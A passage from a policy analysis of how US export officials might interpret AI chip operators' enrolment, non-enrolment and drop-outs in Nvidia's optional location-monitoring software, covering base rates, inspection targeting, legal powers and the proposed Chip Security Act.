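| All or nearly all of its chips | 2 | 380 | 0.5% |
| Only some of its chips | 6 | 95 | 5.9% |
| None of its chips | 2 | 475 | 0.4% |

In this example, companies that enrol no chips are slightly less likely than average to be diverting them. Companies with a real business to protect have enrolled, including the dishonest ones, and their missing chips appear as gaps in coverage. If diverting companies almost never enrolled, partial enrolment would be much less worrying. The official therefore has to judge whether smugglers are likely to enrol some of their chips or none before deciding whether partial enrolment is more suspicious than no enrolment.

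The purchase records that show such a gap can also help explain it. If the missing 400 chips are all an older model, or if a few are missing from every shipment, the reason may be age or ordinary faults. If they are the same Blackwell model as the enrolled ones and all arrived in one delivery, the official has more reason to ask where that delivery went.

### When an enrolled chip stops reporting

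The official can infer more from a drop-out, an enrolled chip that stops reporting, than from a chip that never enrolled. The software used to work on the chip and the operator used to accept it, so the official can rule out most of the reasons an operator might have for never enrolling. The record also shows when the reports stopped and what the chip was doing at the time, so the official can compare the date with the operator's repairs, deliveries and sales.

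But hardware often fails. If faults, repairs and replacement silenced 1% of enrolled chips each month, 100,000 enrolled chips would produce 1,000 innocent drop-outs a month. If smugglers also took 50 enrolled chips a month, fewer than 5% of all drop-outs would be diversions. The 1% is an assumption, and the true rate could be quite different, but at any realistic rate one silent GPU is only weak evidence of smuggling.

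A chip's last readings can help show why it stopped reporting. A chip that logged more and more errors beforehand probably failed, while a healthy chip that stopped without warning is harder to explain. The readings are unsigned, so the operator could falsify them, but it would have to start before removing the chip.

#### Many chips at once

If 60 of the company's 600 enrolled chips stop reporting on the same afternoon, separate hardware faults are not a believable explanation, because a 1% monthly failure rate would account for only about six chips in a whole month. But a broken network switch, a power failure or a faulty software update could easily cut off 60 chips together. A problem at Nvidia's end could cut off several operators' chips at once, so the official should check whether other companies' chips also stopped reporting.

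How long chips stay silent is a better guide to whether they have been diverted than how many drop out. An operator usually wants its expensive servers back in service quickly, whereas a chip on its way to China is unlikely to report again. Suppose that one in 1,000 sudden group drop-outs is the start of a diversion, and that diverted chips never report again. The table shows how the probability of diversion rises over time if operators resolve 90% of innocent outages within a day, 99% within a week and 99.9% within a month.

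| Time since the chips stopped reporting | Innocent outages not yet resolved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| One week | 1% | 100 | 9% |
| One month | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |

This calculation leaves out operators that remove chips permanently, for example to retire old servers or sell them legally. If 5% of innocent group drop-outs were permanent, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 20, and the chance of diversion would stay around 2% however long the official waited. After the first month, the official would learn more from a recycler's or buyer's receipt than from waiting another month for the chips to report.

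A drop-out can also point to a different violation. An operator that rents more computing power to Chinese companies than BIS allows might delete the agent to hide how busy its servers are. An official who visited and closed the case after counting the chips would miss this violation.

Drop-outs reveal only diversions of chips that someone had already enrolled. They are therefore more likely to expose a thief, or an operator that decides to divert chips after enrolling them, than an operator that planned the diversion from the start.

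### Ships that switch off their trackers

Such gaps also occur in the tracking of fishing vessels. Many vessels carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity and position to help prevent collisions, but crews can switch it off. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched 3.7 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019 for gaps that were probably deliberate.

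Most of the researchers' work was excluding innocent gaps. They ignored gaps shorter than 12 hours, gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where crowded traffic interferes with signals, and gaps in areas where satellites received few messages. They counted the remaining gaps only if the vessel had been transmitting regularly in the 12 hours before it went silent. On test data with known answers, 86% of the gaps this method flagged were deliberate, and it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the innocent ones.

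The researchers found 55,368 suspected cases of switching off, which hid 3% to 6% of the vessels' activity. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had done it at least once. Such common behaviour can't be strong evidence of crime by itself. If 40% of law-abiding vessels switched off their trackers at some point, the likelihood ratio in favour of illegal fishing would be at most 2.5, even if every illegal vessel did the same.

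Where a vessel switched off its tracker was more informative. Welch and colleagues compared the places where vessels switched off with the places where they fished normally. The best overall predictor of switching off was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships loitering at sea, perhaps to collect catches from fishing boats. Crews can use such transfers to launder illegally caught fish. Vessels also switched off unusually often at the edges of other countries' fishing zones. One such vessel, the *Oyang 77*, switched off its tracker nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing illegally inside.

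The same data also showed many innocent reasons for switching off a tracker. Tuna boats often did so near areas with pirates. Trawlers did so over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the grounds from competitors. Off Alaska, US authorities could still follow American trawlers through a separate compulsory system, so those crews were hiding from rivals rather than from the government. In one case the researchers could confirm that a vessel had transferred its catch while its tracker was off, which looked like the behaviour they were worried about, but both ships had permission.

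Sanctions authorities also treat a gap in AIS tracking as a reason to ask questions. In a 2020 advisory, the US State Department, Treasury and Coast Guard listed switching off AIS among the deceptive practices of ships that evade sanctions. They acknowledged that safety concerns and poor reception can also cause gaps, and encouraged shipping companies, insurers and banks to look into a vessel's tracking history.

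A ship that switches off AIS is comparable to a chip operator that drops out of monitoring, but not to one that never enrolled. International rules require large ships on international voyages to carry AIS and normally to keep it on, so a large cargo ship's missing signal has to be explained. The rules for fishing vessels vary by country, region and size, and Welch and colleagues often could not tell whether switching off was legal. An operator that never installed an optional program has broken no rule and does not have to explain why it isn't enrolled.

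Ships are also easier to find again than GPUs. A crew that switches off its ship's tracker usually switches it back on, and the positions recorded before and after the gap limit where the ship can have been in between. Satellites and port records may fill in more of the route. If a GPU leaves its data center for good, the official has only its last reported position, and satellites cannot pick it out inside another building.

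## Using enrolment records to decide whom to inspect

An official can at least visit a missing chip's last reported position. But BIS can visit only a few of the places that receive controlled goods, and time spent at honest data centers leaves less for dishonest ones. Even weak evidence about individual operators is useful if it improves BIS's choice of sites.

### BIS's leads and its capacity to follow them

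Most of BIS's existing sources of leads, such as trade data, intelligence and tips, don't need the buyer's cooperation. Kondi, for example, traced smuggling routes by combining Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and corporate data. US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters story summarised in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*. Reason adds that such tracking requires a warrant or the company's consent, so it suits shipments already under suspicion better than routine monitoring.

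BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterwards, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. That is about 25 checks per country, and they cover every kind of controlled export, not only chips.

Export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If 12 people did all those checks, they averaged about 135 each in the year, or more than one every two working days.

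By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and 299 enforcement positions in all. Kessler (2026), who runs the agency, asked Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* for money to raise those numbers to 65 and 669. Kessler told a House committee that BIS enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. A year earlier, BIS (2025) reported in its budget request that agents had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan, so it is hard to judge how many staff would be enough.

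An agent who already has 19 leads waiting gains little from another, so enrolment records would help more if they showed which of the 19 to follow first.

### What the records would add, and whether BIS can get them

One advantage of enrolment records is that BIS could inspect sooner. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect location check could give BIS an early signal of suspicious activity. Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers often use shell companies that import GPUs legally into a third country, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. An inspector who arrives a year after delivery may find nobody to question. If the buyer had promised to enrol 500 chips within a month and none had reported, BIS could visit while the company still had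 an office.

The records could also spare inspectors some visits. If they received a tip that an operator had never installed its servers, recent attested reports from the servers' chips would show that somebody had installed them, though not necessarily in which country.

To rank sites, BIS would need to know only how many chips went to each, how many of those have enrolled and when they last reported. But Nvidia holds the enrolment data, and no published rule gives BIS routine access to it. BIS could make reports a condition of a licence, or demand records from Nvidia during an investigation. Nvidia or the operators could also volunteer them.

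The delivery figures may be harder to get, since chips pass through several sellers. CNAS suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Chip Security Act would add to this by making exporters report credible evidence of diversion and letting the Secretary of Commerce collect data from them.

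CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, however often the chip changes owners. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence has such a conflict because Nvidia runs the service and sells chips to the companies it covers.

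### Twenty visits to 200 sites

Suppose licence records give BIS a list of 200 data centers, and it has the staff to visit 20 of them this year. Suppose also that ten of the 200 are diverting chips, and that an inspector who visits one of those ten always discovers the diversion.

If BIS picks sites at random, it will find one diverting site on average:

20 × 10 ÷ 200 = 1

There is also about a one in three chance that it finds none.

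Now suppose that 90% of the 190 compliant sites have enrolled, along with two of the ten diverting ones. That leaves 27 silent sites, of which 19 are compliant and eight are diverting. If BIS makes all 20 visits among them, it will find about six:

20 × 8 ÷ 27 ≈ 5.9

It is also certain to find at least one, because it will leave only seven silent sites unvisited.

The same rule doesn't help if only 20% of compliant sites have enrolled. There are then 160 unenrolled sites, and 20 visits among them find one diverting site on average, the same as 20 visits chosen at random from all sites. Compliant and diverting sites are equally likely to be unenrolled, so the likelihood ratio of non-enrolment is 1.

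| Compliant sites that enrol | Silent compliant sites | All silent sites | Diverting sites found in 20 visits to silent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 179 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 152 | 160 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 95 | 103 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 38 | 46 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 27 | 5.9 |

In the first row, BIS does slightly worse than if it picked operators at random, because diverting operators are more likely to enrol than honest ones. Only about 1% of Nvidia's chips are enrolled, so BIS has no reason yet to target operators in general for not enrolling.

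Random choice is also a low standard. BIS might already find three or four of the ten with its other information. If trade data had already pointed to the same eight silent companies, their silence would add nothing.

Enrolment is more useful when combined with a different kind of warning sign, such as a power supply too small for the servers the company ordered. If six of the eight silent diverting sites had that problem and only four of the 19 silent compliant ones did, BIS could find six diverting sites by visiting those ten, and use its other ten visits elsewhere.

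### How diverting operators would adapt

Operators would soon notice that BIS was inspecting silent sites, and those diverting chips could respond by enrolling the chips they still had. If six of the eight silent diverting sites did this, there would be 21 silent sites, only two of them diverting, and 20 visits would find 1.9 on average. If all eight did it, none of the remaining silent sites would be diverting chips, and BIS would do much worse by visiting them than by picking sites at random.

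Enrolment still has drawbacks for an operator that diverts chips. The operator can't later send an enrolled chip to China without causing a drop-out, and it has given BIS a list of chips to compare with the delivery records.

Suppose BIS now looks for sites that have enrolled only some of their chips. After the six have joined, eight diverting sites are enrolled, and all eight have gaps because some of their chips are gone. If 20% of the 171 enrolled compliant sites also have gaps, that adds 34 sites. In 20 visits to these 42 sites, BIS would find 3.8 diverting ones on average, twice as many as in 20 visits to the silent sites.

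BIS can improve its results further by asking operators for an explanation before sending inspectors. If warehouse receipts or repair records cleared half of the 34 compliant sites and none of the diverting ones, 25 sites would remain. Twenty visits would then find 6.4 diverting sites on average, slightly more than BIS found before the operators adapted. This depends on accurate delivery records and on documents that a diverting operator can't easily forge.

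A determined operator could close the gap with false records. This is easiest for Hopper chips, which Fleet Intelligence can't attest. The operator might also exploit errors in the location estimate. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* notes that smugglers could keep chips in areas where timing-based location estimates are ambiguous.

But an operator that files false records takes a risk it could avoid by not enrolling, because it has made a claim that can be checked. If it tells BIS that 400 absent chips are in Kuala Lumpur, an inspector can ask to see any one of them, and the false statement may itself be an offence. Prosecutors do bring such charges, and BIS's annual report includes the conviction of a man who filed false export information for a stolen-vehicle smuggling operation.

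#### Keeping some visits for enrolled sites

If inspectors never visited enrolled sites, an operator diverting chips could avoid inspection just by installing free software. BIS should therefore select some enrolled sites for inspection at random.

Suppose BIS sets aside five of its 20 visits for enrolled sites. In the original example, before anyone adapted, BIS would find 4.4 diverting sites in its 15 visits to silent sites, instead of 5.9 in 20. It would probably find none in its five visits to enrolled sites, since only two of those 173 sites are diverting. Overall, BIS would find one or two fewer diverting sites that year.

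In return, BIS would learn whether the reports were true. Each visit could test hundreds of them, because an inspector can compare every reported serial number and location with the machines in the building. Visits to both groups would also give BIS its first real data on how often compliant and diverting operators enrol. BIS would have to keep to the lottery, because letting officers choose the sites that were easiest to reach would introduce another selection effect.

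If BIS made five visits in a year and found nothing wrong, it could be 95% sure only that fewer than about 45% of enrolled sites were diverting chips. After five such years, or 25 visits, the limit would fall to about 11%.

The deterrent would be weak too. An enrolled site would face a 3% chance of a visit each year, compared with 56% for a silent one, so a diverting operator would still prefer to enrol. BIS could raise the 3% by accrediting outside auditors, an option Avellar (2026) discusses in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. It could also use video inspections, which Avellar considers cheaper than visits but easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated footage.

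### Whether pinging is cheaper than inspection

CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to test whether ping-based verification, which relies on timed replies, could find diverted chips more cheaply than physical inspections. For each scenario, they modelled what both methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario.

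The result is impressive because it doesn't depend on one favourable set of numbers. But any assumption common to all the scenarios could bias every result in the same direction, however many scenarios there are.

Much of the cost of pinging comes from the trusted servers, known as landmarks, that send the signals and time the replies. R Street's critique quotes CSET's estimate that a global network would need between 39 and 500 of them. Transformer cites a figure from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, of roughly $25,000 a year for each landmark, which would bring the network's cost to between about $1 million and $12.5 million a year. CSIS cites an estimate of less than $1 million for the firmware update that would let chips reply quickly enough.

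Those figures leave out the security risk that worries R Street. The chip would sign its replies inside a protected area that isolates its keys and data from the rest of the machine. R Street argues that opening a network path to that area would give attackers a way in, and says that CSET doesn't fully weigh this risk. R Street also notes that some controlled chips have no such area.

The most important assumption for optional monitoring is how many operators refuse. Feldgoise did not mention a refusal rate when he described the simulation. CSET treats noncompliance as a problem of policy design and proposes a single responsible body partly to reduce it. The simulation therefore compares two detection methods and is not evidence that optional pinging works better than inspection.

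If operators refuse to enrol their chips, pinging could find fewer diverted chips per dollar than inspections. Suppose that pinging would find ten times as many per dollar if every chip had to reply. If operators had enrolled only 2% of the diverted chips, pinging would find a fiftieth as many, while the landmarks would cost about the same. It would then find only a fifth as many per dollar as inspections, which don't depend on enrolment because an inspector can visit a site where nobody has installed anything.

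In practice, BIS would use both. Avellar suggests starting with timing checks, then following up with a video or site inspection if something looks wrong. Because the system is optional, BIS also has to decide when a lack of reports is suspicious enough to investigate.

### What non-enrolment can justify in law

Under export law, BIS can ask questions without evidence of wrongdoing, but it can impose a fine only if there has been a violation.

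The closest official guidance came out seven months before Nvidia's software. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 13 May, gives exporters 11 new "red flags". Several concern the buyer's history, such as a customer that received no advanced chips before the controls of October 2022. Others concern the buyer's premises, such as a delivery address at a law office, or a data center whose operator can't confirm that it has enough power and cooling. One applies to cloud companies that can't confirm that their users are headquartered outside China.

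The guidance doesn't list failure to enrol in monitoring as a red flag. It does say that a customer's unwillingness to attest to requested information "may be a red flag", but "attest" there refers to a written assurance from the customer, not a digital signature from a chip. An exporter could reasonably treat a refusal to enrol as similar. The two are much less similar if the customer gives every written assurance and offers to let an auditor in, because the guidance recommends site visits or independent auditors to confirm a data center's claims.

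#### A question or a visit

An exporter or BIS can ask an operator why it hasn't enrolled. A refusal to answer would be more informative than the failure to enrol, since most innocent reasons are easy to give.

BIS can also request an end-use check, although it can't force a data center in another country to admit its inspectors. Refusing or delaying a check can put a company on BIS's Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose honesty the agency has been unable to confirm. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, testified that BIS added 31 parties in China to the list in 2023 because they had failed to schedule timely checks. An operator that declines Nvidia's software but agrees to a timely check has given BIS no such reason to list it.

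#### A refused licence

BIS has more freedom when an exporter needs a licence. For a sale to Malaysia or one of the four other high-risk countries, for example, it can weigh the buyer's failure to enrol along with everything else it knows. It can also grant the licence on condition that the operator enrols or accepts inspections.

Even where the general rules require no licence, the EAR allow BIS to notify a particular exporter that it needs one for a specific product, buyer or use because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to a prohibited end use. In April 2025, BIS used such a notice to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

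The test for issuing a notice is risk, so BIS need not prove that anyone has broken the law. A company that had not enrolled, had no online presence and would not say who owned it might well meet that test. A notice based on non-enrolment alone would be hard to justify while most honest companies have not enrolled either.

#### A penalty

The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000 per violation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Declining optional software is not a violation, so BIS can't fine an operator for it.

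If a licence required an operator to enrol its chips, failure to enrol them could lead to an enforcement case. Torres Trade Law, a law firm, describes a similar case in which BIS alleged that the technology company Teledyne had failed to keep records of product demonstrations in China. Teledyne's licence required those records, including the date, the customer and the model or serial number.

BIS can also seriously harm a foreign company that has committed no violation. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS warns that it may put companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to US goods, for acting against US national security or foreign policy. Its example is training AI models that could support Chinese military intelligence. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* warned clients that this can happen "even where there is no violation". Not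 installing a program is very different from BIS's example, and BIS would need evidence of what the company had done.

#### Should a lawful refusal count against an operator?

There is a good case against treating a company's refusal to enrol as a reason to inspect it. If the law lets a company refuse, it is unfair to punish the company for refusing. The practice would also turn one supplier's product into a legal requirement without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally gets.

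The punishment would also fall mainly on innocent companies. Even in the favourable example with 90% enrolment, 19 of the 27 silent sites are honest. CSIS points out that honest companies can also be silent because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

A site's silence can justify an inquiry without establishing guilt. Avellar argues that in verification generally, a suspicious result should lead to an investigation, and enforcement should follow only if the investigation confirms a violation. Eight of the 27 silent sites, or 30%, are diverting chips. That rate is ample reason to visit all 27, but far too low to justify fining any of them for silence alone.

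The reply is convincing for questions and visits, which might take an honest operator a few days' work, but less convincing for licences. If BIS refused licences for all 27 silent sites, it would stop supplies to eight diverting operators and 19 honest ones, and the lack of a formal accusation would matter little to the honest ones. Delaying licences can also do harm, since BIS already takes an average of 62 days to process an application.

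BIS could limit the damage by telling operators what other evidence it will accept, such as an independent audit. It should also record when a silent operator passes an inspection, so that it doesn't inspect that operator again the following year for the same silence unless it has a new reason for suspicion.

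## What changes when enrolment is rewarded or required

In the summer of 2026, an operator that ignored Fleet Intelligence lost little beyond free maintenance data. By the end of November, a cloud company in Malaysia that ignored it could reportedly lose its status as an official Nvidia partner, and perhaps its supply of new chips. As the penalties for refusing grow, more operators enrol, including some that divert chips, so enrolment becomes weaker evidence of honesty. Refusal also becomes stronger evidence of a problem, because fewer honest operators are willing to accept the penalties.

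### Four arrangements compared

Enrolment can be voluntary, rewarded (for example, with faster licensing), a condition of a sale or licence, or required by law. The table compares these arrangements for 1,000 hypothetical operators, 50 of which divert chips. As before, h and s are the enrolment rates of compliant and diverting operators, respectively. An operator counts as enrolled if it enrols at least one of its chips.

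| Arrangement | h | s | Chance that an enrolled operator diverts | Chance that a non-enrolled operator diverts | What refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 30% | 10% | 1.7% | 6.3% | The operator has used its right to refuse |
| Reward | 70% | 60% | 4.3% | 6.6% | The operator has given up the reward |
| Condition of sale or licence | 96% | 80% | 4.2% | 21% | The operator loses the sale or licence, or breaks terms it has accepted |
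| Legal duty | 98% | 86% | 4.4% | 27% | The operator has broken the law |

When enrolment is a free choice, few diverting operators enrol, so an official who learns that a company has enrolled can lower their estimate of the chance of diversion from 5% to 1.7%. In the other three rows, the estimate stays above 4% because diverting operators want licences and new chips as much as anyone else does, so they enrol too. Even if every compliant operator enrols (h = 100%), the likelihood ratio of enrolment (h ÷ s) is only 1 ÷ s, which is 1.25 when 80% of diverting operators enrol.

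Rewarding enrolment doesn't make staying out much stronger evidence of diversion. In the second row, 285 compliant operators still don't enrol, perhaps because they already have all the chips they need, so the 20 diverting operators that also stay out are hard to tell apart from them. Requiring enrolment leaves only 38 compliant operators outside, and the chance that an operator that hasn't enrolled is diverting chips rises to 21%.

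With these invented numbers, an operator's decision to enrol tells the official least when enrolment is rewarded. The reward removes most of the reassurance that enrolling would give, yet not enrolling still isn't suspicious. The official does gain coverage, because 695 operators now send reports instead of 290.

BIS could make a reward more useful by setting a stricter standard for it, such as offering faster licences only to operators with at least 95% of their delivered chips reporting. An operator that had sent 400 of its 1,000 chips to China would then have to fake reports from at least 350 chips to qualify. The same standard would also help if enrolment were a condition or a legal duty.

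Nvidia's rule for partners in Southeast Asia, which Tom's Hardware described in early November, is closer to a reward than to a condition of sale, because a provider without official partner status can presumably still buy Nvidia servers from a manufacturer.

A requirement also lets the seller or BIS act when an operator refuses to enrol, without having to show that any chips are missing. But most operators that break the rule may have done nothing else wrong. In the last row of the table, 26 operators fail to enrol, and 19 of them are not diverting chips. The penalty for failing to enrol should therefore fit that offence, not the smuggling it might conceal.

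### What Nvidia has and hasn't announced

Nvidia described its new requirement in a single sentence of the 30 November announcement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) interpreted it as making Fleet Intelligence a condition of buying chips. That is plausible, but Nvidia did not mention purchases or contracts. It also left out most of the terms an official would need to interpret a refusal.

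| Question | What Nvidia announced | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who must enrol? | Neocloud providers outside the US, with no definition | A telecoms company that rents out some GPUs, or an American neocloud's Malaysian subsidiary, might not count |
| Which models? | No list | Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper chips |
| Does it cover chips already installed? | Nothing | Most diverted chips left the seller before the requirement |
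| What share of a fleet must enrol? | Nothing | Without a minimum, one server might be enough |
| When does it start? | No date | An operator can't have missed a deadline that doesn't exist |
| Who sees the data? | Customers can use it for BIS audits | BIS may see only what the operator shows it |
| What follows refusal? | Nothing | Operators can't tell how much they would lose |

Huang's written testimony three days later filled none of these gaps.

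Whether the requirement exposes past diversion could depend on whether it covers installed chips and what share of the fleet must be enrolled. Suppose the company in Malaysia has enrolled 600 of its 1,000 GPUs, has secretly sent the other 400 to China and now orders 500 more. If the requirement covers only new chips, the company can comply by enrolling the 500. If it covers every chip in the company's data centers, the company can still comply, because the missing 400 are no longer there. Only a rule covering every chip the company had ever received would require it to explain why only 1,100 of the 1,500 were reporting.

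An operator that planned to divert chips would want to do it before enrolling them, because moving enrolled chips causes drop-outs. A long notice period would give it time. If the requirement took effect immediately, honest operators would be in breach while they were still installing the agent, and their failure to report would reveal little. Nvidia could limit both problems by asking for a full list of serial numbers straight away and allowing more time to install the software.

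Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government about smuggling, but he did not promise BIS regular access to Fleet Intelligence records. Because Nvidia runs the service, it could presumably give BIS a list of neoclouds that had refused to enrol, or of chips that had stopped reporting. It has not announced that it will.

### Nvidia's leverage over chips it has sold

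Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, so it can't switch off a chip whose owner refuses to enrol. To enforce an enrolment requirement, it has to threaten to withhold something the operator still wants.

Withholding future chips is probably the most effective threat. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia now won't allocate chips to a neocloud until the company names its customers and says how much computing power each needs. Nvidia can also reclaim the chips if the data center isn't ready on time. Demand still exceeds supply, so Nvidia's allocation decisions largely determine which neoclouds can grow. Nvidia declined to comment on these terms and has not published them.

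The customer lists could be as useful as the location data, since Fleet Intelligence can't show who rents a chip. Nvidia could check the lists against the cap it reportedly places on partners' Chinese business, which Stan described. Nvidia would still depend on the operators to name their customers truthfully.

Nvidia can also apply pressure through the companies that build servers around its chips. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, reports that Nvidia told manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro to suspend shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. If Nvidia gave these manufacturers the name of an operator that refused to enrol, the operator might not be able to buy from them either.

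Support and software updates offer weaker leverage. Nvidia could refuse to repair or troubleshoot unenrolled chips, which would hurt a neocloud with paying customers. But chips that already work will keep working on their existing software. Withholding security updates would also expose the operator's tenants to attack, including tenants who had no say in whether it enrolled. Nvidia has not threatened to withhold support or updates.

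All these threats work best on operators that expect to stay in business and buy again. These include dishonest cloud companies with a reputation to protect, so the requirement could bring many of them into the system and put their remaining chips on record. It has little effect on pass-through companies, which don't plan to buy again.

#### Resold and smuggled chips

A sales contract binds only the companies that agree to it. Suppose a neocloud sells 200 used GPUs to a broker, who sells them to a company in China. That company has promised Nvidia nothing and doesn't expect repairs or new chips from it, so it will run the GPUs without the agent. Nvidia could make its customers pass the enrolment requirement on to anyone who buys their used chips, and cut off those that didn't. But after two or three sales, it might not know which company was at fault.

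Threatening to stop supplies also fails if someone else will supply the operator. Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia had reportedly stopped selling to it. McGuire names Aivres as one possible source. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US Entity List. Companies could sell chips to Aivres without a licence because the export controls don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. A requirement aimed at neoclouds outside the country wouldn't apply to an American server maker.

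### The Chip Security Act

A legal duty would apply whether or not an operator wanted more chips. The Chip Security Act would create one, but only for chips that change hands or cross borders.

#### Where the bill stands

According to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Senate version of the bill dates from 8 May 2025. The House version dates from a week later. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Neither chamber had passed the standalone bill by spring 2026.

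Supporters then tried to attach the chip security bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, offered a chip security section for the House version (Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). In July, a news story republished in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that the chip security bill would be in the manager's amendment to the Senate version, a package of changes from the senators in charge of the defence bill. The amendment would also include two other chip bills: the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

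*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was still under consideration for inclusion in the Senate bill.

The Chip Security Act gained support in December. On the day of Huang's hearing, Senator Scott signalled for the first time that he backed a slate of bills to restrict chip sales to China, which members of his committee want in the defence package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Two days later, McGuire predicted that Congress would probably pass three measures to strengthen export controls by the end of the year. But the Act is not yet law, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters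 will have to reintroduce it.

#### What it would require

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the Act that the House committee approved. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce one year after enactment, instead of the original bill's 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether a chip had been diverted.

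The mechanism need not be software. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations (written assurances) and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The Secretary would decide which to require. Operators would be in breach if they had no approved mechanism at all. But if the Secretary accepted audits, an operator could lawfully refuse Fleet Intelligence and let an auditor count its chips, and its refusal would be no more suspicious than it is today.

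Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text requires only "periodic" audits, so an operator could have time to move evidence before the auditors arrived. This criticism is fair because smugglers have already used advance warning to fool inspectors. The Secretary could deal with the problem by accepting only audits carried out at short notice.

Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because the Secretary would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law this month, the last requirements might not come until December 2030.

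#### What would happen when a chip went silent

The committee's text also orders a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. At present, an operator doesn't have to tell anyone why an enrolled chip has stopped reporting. Under the Act, if Commerce chose a mechanism like Fleet Intelligence, the company would have to tell BIS if the chip didn't resume reporting within that time.

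The length of that grace period would greatly affect how many reports BIS receives about ordinary faults. If the Act covered a million chips and such faults silenced 1% of them each month, BIS could receive 10,000 of these reports a month. If operators fixed 99% of the faults within the grace period, it would receive 100. CBO expects the Act to require the equivalent of 10 full-time BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would also be writing rules and processing licences, so they might be able to handle 100 reports a month but could not handle 10,000.

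#### Chips already sold

The Act would probably not cover most chips already installed abroad. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) required a mechanism "before" a chip was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. That wording left out, for example, a GPU that had reached Kuala Lumpur in 2024 and stayed there.

The March 2026 wording is less clear. It drops the word "before" and applies to any covered chip "that is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". The more natural reading is that the duty arises when a chip next moves or changes hands, though Commerce might argue that it also covers chips exported years ago. If the operator in Kuala Lumpur sold its GPU to a company in Thailand after the rule took effect, the chip would then need a mechanism. The same duty would apply to a smuggler who moved the chip to China, but the smuggler would ignore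 it.

On the narrower reading, coverage would grow slowly. If a country had 100,000 controlled chips when the rule began and received 50,000 more each year, the rule would cover a third of them after one year and half after two, assuming none of the older chips moved. In the meantime, BIS would have to know when a chip had arrived before it could treat that chip's failure to report as a breach.

Two other powers in the Act could help with older chips. One would let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, though Rehman points out that keeping it would be optional. The other, according to CBO, would require companies that make, sell or transfer the chips to give Commerce information on request, even if they didn't need a licence. Both could help BIS work out how many chips an operator had received.

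### Consent, cost and who should enforce the rules

Part of Nvidia's case for software that customers install themselves is that foreign companies may be more willing to buy American chips if they can inspect the monitoring agent's code and decide whether to run it. Transformer reported in 2025 that Nvidia saw a loss of trust among overseas customers as a threat to its market share. An operator that wants the maintenance data also has a reason to keep the agent working, but an operator pressured into installing it may not.

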